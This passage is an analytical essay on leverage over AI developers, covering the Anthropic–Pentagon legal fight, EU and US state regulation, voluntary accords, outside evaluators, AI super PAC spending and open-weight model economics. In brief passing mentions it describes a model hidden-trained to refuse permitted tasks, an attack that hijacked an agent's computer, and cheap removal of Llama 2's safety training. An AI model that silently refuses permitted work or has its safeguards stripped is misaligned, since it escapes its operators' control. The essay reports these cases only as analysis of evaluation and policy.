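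Anthropic's revenue kept growing and its November listing succeeded, so it avoided the worst outcome. Government lawyers had already cited its rising valuation in court. Judge Rita Lin replied that she had suspended the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began, so Anthropic's growth wasn't evidence of what a full ban would have done.

### Two designations in two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

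| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism | Claude's built-in limits could make it unreliable |
| Latest position | Designation blocked | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

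Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, which the First Amendment forbids. Her evidence included an email in which the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Michael sent it the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and his statement is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic in their unrelated business, but she left the department free to choose another supplier.

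The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In its September ruling, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse military tasks that the contract allowed.

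The fear that a developer could hide a limit in a model isn't absurd, because a developer that can't touch a model after delivery still decides how to train it beforehand. But Lin had noted that the department tests each new model before using it, and that the government hadn't explained why those tests would miss such a limit. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She didn't think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

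Supporters of the designation defend it on democratic grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its technology. An elected government has a better claim than a company's executives to decide how to fight, but that is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department do. It doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its own accounts.

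Seventeen former national security officials argued the opposite in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article that draws on Reuters. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,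 thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### Who gave way

Anthropic kept the two restrictions and responded to Hegseth's announcement by saying that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Either it valued the restrictions more than the revenue it expected to lose, or it expected the courts to block the worst of the threat. If Anthropic feared losing $4 billion under the full ban but saw only a one-in-four chance that the ban would survive in court, its expected loss from refusing would fall to $1 billion.

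Instead, the department changed suppliers. By June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer depend on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified work would soon follow. The US military still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The department evidently needed months to replace a product it called a security risk, which gave Anthropic some temporary leverage.

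Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Officials discussed cooperation on it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael was still calling the company a supply chain risk on television on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. When asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities" and supply chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

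The limits OpenAI describes in its Pentagon contracts look similar to Anthropic's. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted them, its quarrel with Anthropic was at least partly about the company's public defiance, as Lin concluded. But the contracts' wording may give the Pentagon more freedom than OpenAI's summary suggests. Amodei called OpenAI's announced safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo.

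### A tenth of Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy just under 10 percent of Intel, the main American hope for a rival to TSMC, for $8.9 billion (433.3 million shares at $20.47 each). The money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, so Intel gave up shares for support it had expected to receive anyway.

Owning a tenth of Intel gave the government very few rights. Intel's announcement described the stake as passive, with no seat on the board and no special access to information. The government also promised to vote with the board on most matters, whereas an ordinary investor with a stake that size could threaten to vote against the directors.

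The deal's one real constraint on Intel is that it discourages the company from selling control of its factories. If Intel ever owns less than 51 percent of its foundry business, which runs the factories, the government can buy about 5 percent more of Intel at $20 a share. With Intel's shares at $50, for example, the government would pay $4.8 billion for about $12 billion worth of shares, at the expense of the other shareholders. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said soon after the deal that the company was unlikely to sell a majority of the foundry anyway, so this right probably hasn't changed much.

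Trump showed more influence over Intel before the government owned any of it. On 7 August 2025 he demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over Tan's ties to Chinese companies. Tan met him within days and kept his job, and later that month Intel agreed to sell the government shares. State pressure helps explain why the government got them, since Intel risked losing both its grants and its chief executive.

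A single share with special rights can give a state far more control than an ordinary stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government took a "golden share" with no claim on profits but a veto over certain decisions, including some plant closures. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, then reversed the decision after the commerce secretary objected, according to The Wall Street Journal. If the government took a stake in OpenAI, the size of the stake would matter much less than the rights attached to it.

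### A restriction that worked at once

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had held out against the Pentagon for months, but it obeyed these restrictions immediately. It disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Mint, and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the decision. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions.

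A government's power to regulate a company doesn't depend on how much it spends on the company's products. A company can turn down a customer and lose the business, but breaking an export rule is illegal, and the penalties can reach the people who run the company.

### How market access affects design

The European Union has only a few companies that build advanced general-purpose models, the best known being Mistral in France. But its AI Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations have stricter duties, including testing for safety and reporting serious incidents.

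The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter run rate, 3 percent would be about $2 billion.

The EU's influence over design depends on the developer's alternatives. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in Europe, and complying with a new European rule would cost $3 billion a year if it changed its one model for everyone, or $6 billion if it trained and ran a separate European model. The company will change the model everywhere, so customers in Brazil or Japan will get the European version too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect".

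A rule about a feature may have no effect outside Europe. If the company can switch the feature off in Europe for $500 million a year, it will do that and leave the product unchanged elsewhere. If every way of complying costs more than $10 billion, it will leave the European market. European rules on how companies train their models should therefore spread further than rules on the features those models offer users.

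In earlier disputes, mostly about data protection, developers changed their products or delayed launches. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot that year to address questions from the Irish regulator.

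Control over market access gives a government little influence over a product that earns almost nothing in that market. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama models that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Because Meta gives these models away, it lost very little revenue, and European users lost more than it did.

The AI Act's own effect on how developers build models is harder to show. Most leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which helps them demonstrate compliance with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Several signatories had published their own safety policies long before, so some may have agreed mainly to what they were already doing.

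American states also use access to their markets as leverage over developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in SB 315. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with quarterly revenue in the billions. Developers may worry more about lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast, and OpenAI called the suit unfair.

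### How companies push back

Some companies have tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws. OpenAI asked the Trump administration for protection from these laws in March 2025, and two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which did not require Congress's approval. Companies are also spending on elections to get state laws overridden.

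Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer one national law, since 50 different sets of rules are expensive to follow. But the proposed ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. OpenAI has since become more accommodating in California, telling the governor in October 2026 that it supported requirements for effective shutdown controls and annual independent audits. It may believe in these measures, or it may expect some regulation and want to help write it.

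European companies had more success. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Industry pressure was only one reason for the delay. Another was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The postponement left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place.

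The White House Accord of September 2026 imposes less on developers than any of these laws. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business committed to internal controls and outside auditing, but the agreement is voluntary. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

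A company that ignores the accord's dates faces no fine, but it might hesitate to displease an administration that had tried to stop all defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The accord could therefore change companies' conduct even though nobody can enforce it. Hiring an auditor is a cheap way to stay on good terms with the White House, so a company delaying a profitable model because its auditor objected would be much better evidence of influence.

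### Evaluators with little money

A few small organisations influence developers and governments with their findings alone. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete without help. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities and looks for ways around their safeguards. Neither earns much from AI or can order a company to do anything.

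Testing by government institutes can still change a product. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed parts of its system in response. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found an attack that succeeded about half the time in taking over the computer ChatGPT Agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

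OpenAI had strong reasons to make these repairs, which were quick and protected its own customers. The repairs are evidence that outside testers can find problems a developer has missed, but a much harder test of the testers' influence would be whether a developer cancelled a release because of what they found.

The testers also need the developers' cooperation. For the work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models with some protections removed, which ordinary customers couldn't get. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. Evaluators know that a developer that disliked a critical evaluation could offer less access next time.

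American testing before release is also voluntary, including the programme that the National Security Agency runs under an executive order of June 2026. The accord's auditors may not be independent, because the companies will choose them and presumably pay them. The European Commission has more power under the AI Act. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and a developer that refuses them access breaks the law.

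## Election spending and free models as routes to influence

Developers sign voluntary accords to stay on good terms with people already in office, and their owners can also spend money to influence who holds office next. Election spending brings in no revenue, and giving away an expensive model brings in little directly, but both can change the conditions every developer works under. Political donors hope for friendlier laws, while a company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, hopes others will build on its technology.

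### The crypto industry's method

US law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress. But a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or plan its advertising with them.

AI donors copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's network of super PACs. According to The Argument, Fairshake ran advertisements against candidates who opposed cryptocurrency, or in favour of their opponents. In 2024 it spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and both lost. Fairshake probably gained more from politicians it never attacked, because a lawmaker who has watched a colleague lose after a $40 million campaign may quietly drop a bill, at no extra cost to the donors. But the donors need an occasional prominent victory to keep the threat believable.

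Election advertisements funded by the AI industry rarely mention the industry. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the largest AI super PAC network planned to talk about economic opportunity and immigration instead. A win is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI, but the winning candidate still knows that the industry helped.

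### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. By the end of March 2026, its main super PAC had received $75.5 million, of which $75 million came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

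Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards and objects to freezing state laws without adequate federal ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later attributed half of Public First Action's $80 million to Anthropic, so the company had apparently given again.

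Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The gift can still support election spending, because paying for the nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action sent at least $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its network's super PAC for Democrats, according to Transformer.

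Both networks include a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, organises "grassroots" campaigns against stricter regulation, according to Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's tracking project. The secrecy is slightly awkward for Public First Action, which campaigns for openness from AI developers. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it for hiding donors, but accepted that secret donations and secret AI development carry different dangers.

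### Why the totals disagree

The groups announce much larger sums than they list in their filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects campaign finance reports.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total the group announced | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Receipts in FEC filings | $75.5 million for the main super PAC by 31 March | $20.7 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC by 30 September |
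| Reported spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending for or against candidates by the Democratic arm | $18.8 million by 1 December | $18.5 million by 1 December |

The announced totals come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The spending in the third row comes from NDTV Profit, which uses Public First's own number for that group.

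The difference is partly because the groups count money that no super PAC has to report. Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but according to NOTUS that total included money raised by affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Leading the Future's own FEC filing for the same period recorded receipts of $50.3 million. Announced totals can also include promised gifts, which donors may not make. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million.

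Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had raised $25 million by mid-October, of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future itself, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Adding the two committees' receipts together therefore counts that $24.5 million twice.

Spending figures differ mainly in what they cover. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) used FEC filings to calculate that all AI-focused super PACs together had spent $79 million for or against candidates in 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks' reported spending totals at least $117 million, so at least $38 million went elsewhere, for example to state races, staff, other committees or issue campaigns.

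Even the filings don't always show who received the money. A complaint from the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, accused two of Leading the Future's super PACs of sending more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies. The companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

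### Wins in safe seats

In NDTV Profit's count from early November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won seats, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

Leading the Future's much higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective, because a group can have a high win rate without affecting any election. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight who have an even chance. It should expect 44 winners out of 48 even if its advertisements don't change a single vote. A group that backs 17 candidates with even chances should expect only eight or nine winners. Measuring influence requires knowing how much the spending increased each candidate's chance of winning.

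Crypto's results show how large this distortion can be. Fairshake's spokesman claimed it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by closeness and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

AI donors also preferred safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its early successes included two Texas Republicans, whom it supported with about $1.26 million. Both won their primaries outright in races that were never close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI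 elections tell us*.

Spending on safe seats can still be useful to a donor. A representative who never faces a serious opponent may stay in Congress for decades, and even an unnecessary gift can earn some goodwill. Such spending can buy access to the lawmaker, which a win rate doesn't measure.

The networks had little success in close races. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the side backed by AI or crypto money had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided.

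These losses are weaker evidence of failure than they look. Democrats won both houses of Congress in a large national swing that affected all 12 races at once, so the races are closer to one test than to 12. Results in Ohio suggest that such swings matter more than the money. Sherrod Brown lost there in 2024 after the crypto industry spent $40 million against him, but won in 2026 even though it spent $64 million to stop his return.

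### The Bores primary

The two AI networks mostly avoided each other. The main exception was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, as a state assemblyman.

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. Groups supporting AI safety spent $19 million for him, including about $15 million from Public First, according to Fortune (2026). Another of these groups, Dream NYC, got most of its money from one Anthropic employee and one OpenAI employee. Bores still finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

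According to the Los Angeles Times, Leading the Future used its advertisements to point out that a super PAC run by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had supported Bores in 2022. In one, it asked whether that was who should shape "AI safety for our kids". Leading the Future wanted less regulation but didn't argue for that in the advertisements, evidently because it thought Manhattan Democrats wanted more. Public First praised the RAISE Act by name in its own advertisements.

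A single race can't show that attacking a candidate is about twice as effective as supporting one, because Lasher was a strong candidate who might have won without any AI money. A critic of Leading the Future, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), argued that anger at the attacks had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. If so, the $8 million helped him. Nobody can rule that out, because nobody knows how Bores would have done without the attacks.

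The result made little difference to how the district's representative will vote on AI, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised after winning to pursue the same regulation as Bores. If Leading the Future spent its $8 million to have one fewer vote for regulation, the spending didn't achieve that.

The campaign could still have worked as a warning to other politicians. A state lawmaker deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill cares about losing the next election, even if the winner would hold the same views. But the campaign also provoked a reaction. OpenAI employees protested strongly, and Brockman then withdrew his second $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor and the main super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Losing donors after its most prominent victory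 makes the group's future threats less frightening.

### Small sums for an AI company

AI companies and their investors could easily afford to spend much more on elections. Public First's $63 million is about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and leading individuals in the industry had given over $180 million to sympathetic political groups by September. That is less than half a percent of the report's figure of $41 billion for US AI revenue in 2025. Much of the money came from rich individuals, so the comparison shows how affordable such spending is rather than what the companies paid.

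| Spender | 2026 midterm spending |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million |
| Fairshake (crypto) | $166 million |
| Public First | Over $63 million |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million |

Election spending can stop persuading more voters long before a donor runs out of money. Musk spent nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined. About $224 million of his spending supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

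Meta instead concentrated on the states, where most American AI laws come from. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another group that works in state elections.

Lobbying costs much less. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023, while Meta reported about $26 million. Companies must file these reports every quarter and list the bills and agencies involved, but they don't have to disclose what they asked for. The reports also leave out advertising, state lobbying and grants to think tanks, so the totals are a minimum for what companies spend to persuade officials.

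A lobbyist can target a particular clause while lawmakers are deciding on it. Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act reportedly cost $5 million, and Congress dropped the provision. Leading the Future spent more than that on the Bores race alone and can't yet point to a comparable change in the law.

### What the winners have promised

Some politicians Leading the Future supported have already disappointed it. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.13 million in support, wants federal "guardrails" for AI. A super PAC can't make its support conditional on a vote, and most politicians have stronger reasons to listen to their voters. Two thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

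Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, will enter the House in January. Public First supported both, and they will have some influence over what Congress considers, though both might have won without its help in such a good year for Democrats.

A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Since 41 senators can block most bills, donors need fewer allies to stop a law than to pass one. But Leading the Future also wants a new law, because only Congress can replace state AI rules with a single national standard. If the Senate does nothing, the laws in New York and California remain in force. The crypto industry has the same problem. The bill it wanted most, the CLARITY Act, stalled in September without the 60 votes it needed, according to International Business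 Times UK's *'They're F**ked'*.

### What a developer gains from giving a model away

A company that releases an open-weight model gives up the most obvious way to earn money from it, which is charging for access. Any cloud company can download the parameters and sell access itself, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The developer hopes to gain something else, such as customers for its other products or engineers who learn to work with its technology.

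Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has followed this plan with its Qwen models. It offers them in many sizes, mostly under licences that let businesses do almost anything with them, and sells cloud services to run them. By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models from the Hugging Face platform more than 700 million times. Airbnb can run Qwen without paying Alibaba, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on the model for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

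Popular free models also become technical defaults. Programmers write software for the model they already have, and researchers test new methods on it so that others can check their results. Each new tool gives the next user another reason to choose the same model. Developers copy the models' designs too. The Chinese company Moonshot based much of its Kimi K2 model on the published architecture of DeepSeek's V3, which spared Moonshot some expensive experiments. DeepSeek earned nothing from this, but it influenced how a competitor built its system.

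In a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg gave a defensive reason for releasing Meta's Llama models. Apple's control over what Meta's apps could do on iPhones had hurt the company, and he didn't want it to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He also wrote that free release cost Meta less than it would cost OpenAI, because Meta didn't sell access to models. If outsiders improved Llama or made it cheaper to run, Meta's own products would benefit.

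### How free models limit prices

A business that can run a free model will pay only so much more for a closed one. Suppose running the open model costs $c$ per task, the closed model does work worth $g$ more, and switching would cost $x$ per task. The highest price the closed developer can charge is

$$p = c + g + x$$

If running the open model costs $1 per task, switching to it costs another 50 cents, and the closed model's better work is worth $3, the closed developer can charge up to $4.50. If the open model improves until the difference in quality is worth only $1, the maximum falls to $2.50. The closed developer's customers then save $2 per task, even if none of them download the open model.

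A clear example of this came from China in May 2024, when DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price. Within weeks, Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent and Baidu had made two of its models free. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users access to a newer reasoning model, o3-mini. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so DeepSeek may have affected only the terms of the release.

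DeepSeek's effect on OpenAI's release policy is easier to see. Soon after R1 appeared, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In August 2025, the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, though it kept its best models closed. DeepSeek, a much smaller company with little revenue, had apparently helped to change OpenAI's policy.

Free models limit prices less at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from versions less than six months old, so an open model with an average lag would have matched only its older versions. This helps explain how its revenue grew so quickly despite good free alternatives. If the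 lag shrank to three months, free models would compete with much more of what Anthropic sells.

### What a state can gain

A government can benefit from free models even if the companies that make them don't. China can weaken American leverage without making threats, because a good Chinese model that anyone can download gives countries that rely on American AI a better fallback, and so less reason to accept American demands.

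Chinese models appear to be spreading in this way. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as a base for its Southeast Asian language model, after building earlier versions on American models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, partly because its chatbot is free. Chinese developers have also adapted models to run on Huawei's chips. If users abroad adopt these chips along with the free models, China will gain hardware sales.

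In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards. It encouraged American companies to release them, but a government can't easily make a company give away its most valuable product.

### Downloads without control

A free model gives its developer little leverage, because the developer can't threaten to withhold what everyone already has. Anthropic could disable the two models that the US government restricted in June 2026, but DeepSeek couldn't do the same with R1 if the Chinese government asked it to, because copies would keep running on computers around the world.

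Users can also remove restrictions the developer built in. Chinese law requires public AI services to comply with official political limits, and R1 avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer questions on such subjects. Safety measures are just as easy to remove. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can warn people and publish a better version, but it can't recall the old one.

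Licences give the developer a little control. Meta's Llama licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept the model from Meta's largest rivals. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence with almost no conditions. Even a strict licence is useful only if the developer can discover violations and take violators to court.

Download counts exaggerate a model's influence too. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, and a researcher may download ten models and use one. Chinese developers' low AI revenue suggests that few downloads of their models lead to sales. But revenue understates how useful these models are, because a model that saves a foreign company a million dollars may add nothing to anyone's revenue.

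Most of the influence described here depends on developers being able to pay for their next model. Users who adopt a free model expect improvements, and if these stop, they can switch to a competitor at no charge. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. It could draw on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said he worried more about access to advanced chips than about money. Zhipu lost about 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan. Its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 let it seek money from public investors for later models.

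Even Alibaba, which can recover some of its costs through its cloud business, kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed.

Meta tested the strategy on the largest scale. In March 2025 it announced that people had downloaded Llama models more than a billion times. Llama 4 came out a month later and disappointed many developers, and Meta then spent heavily on new researchers and data centres. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta moved from Llama to a new line called Muse and did not release the weights of the first model, Muse Spark.

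Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason for caution about open release, which can't be reversed and does become riskier as models grow more capable. But cost probably mattered too. Meta is spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, which gives it a growing reason to charge for the result, and Llama's openness had let competitors study its methods for free. Meta hasn't given up open release entirely. Llama's billion downloads made it a standard tool for a while, but users still switched to Qwen when Alibaba offered something better.
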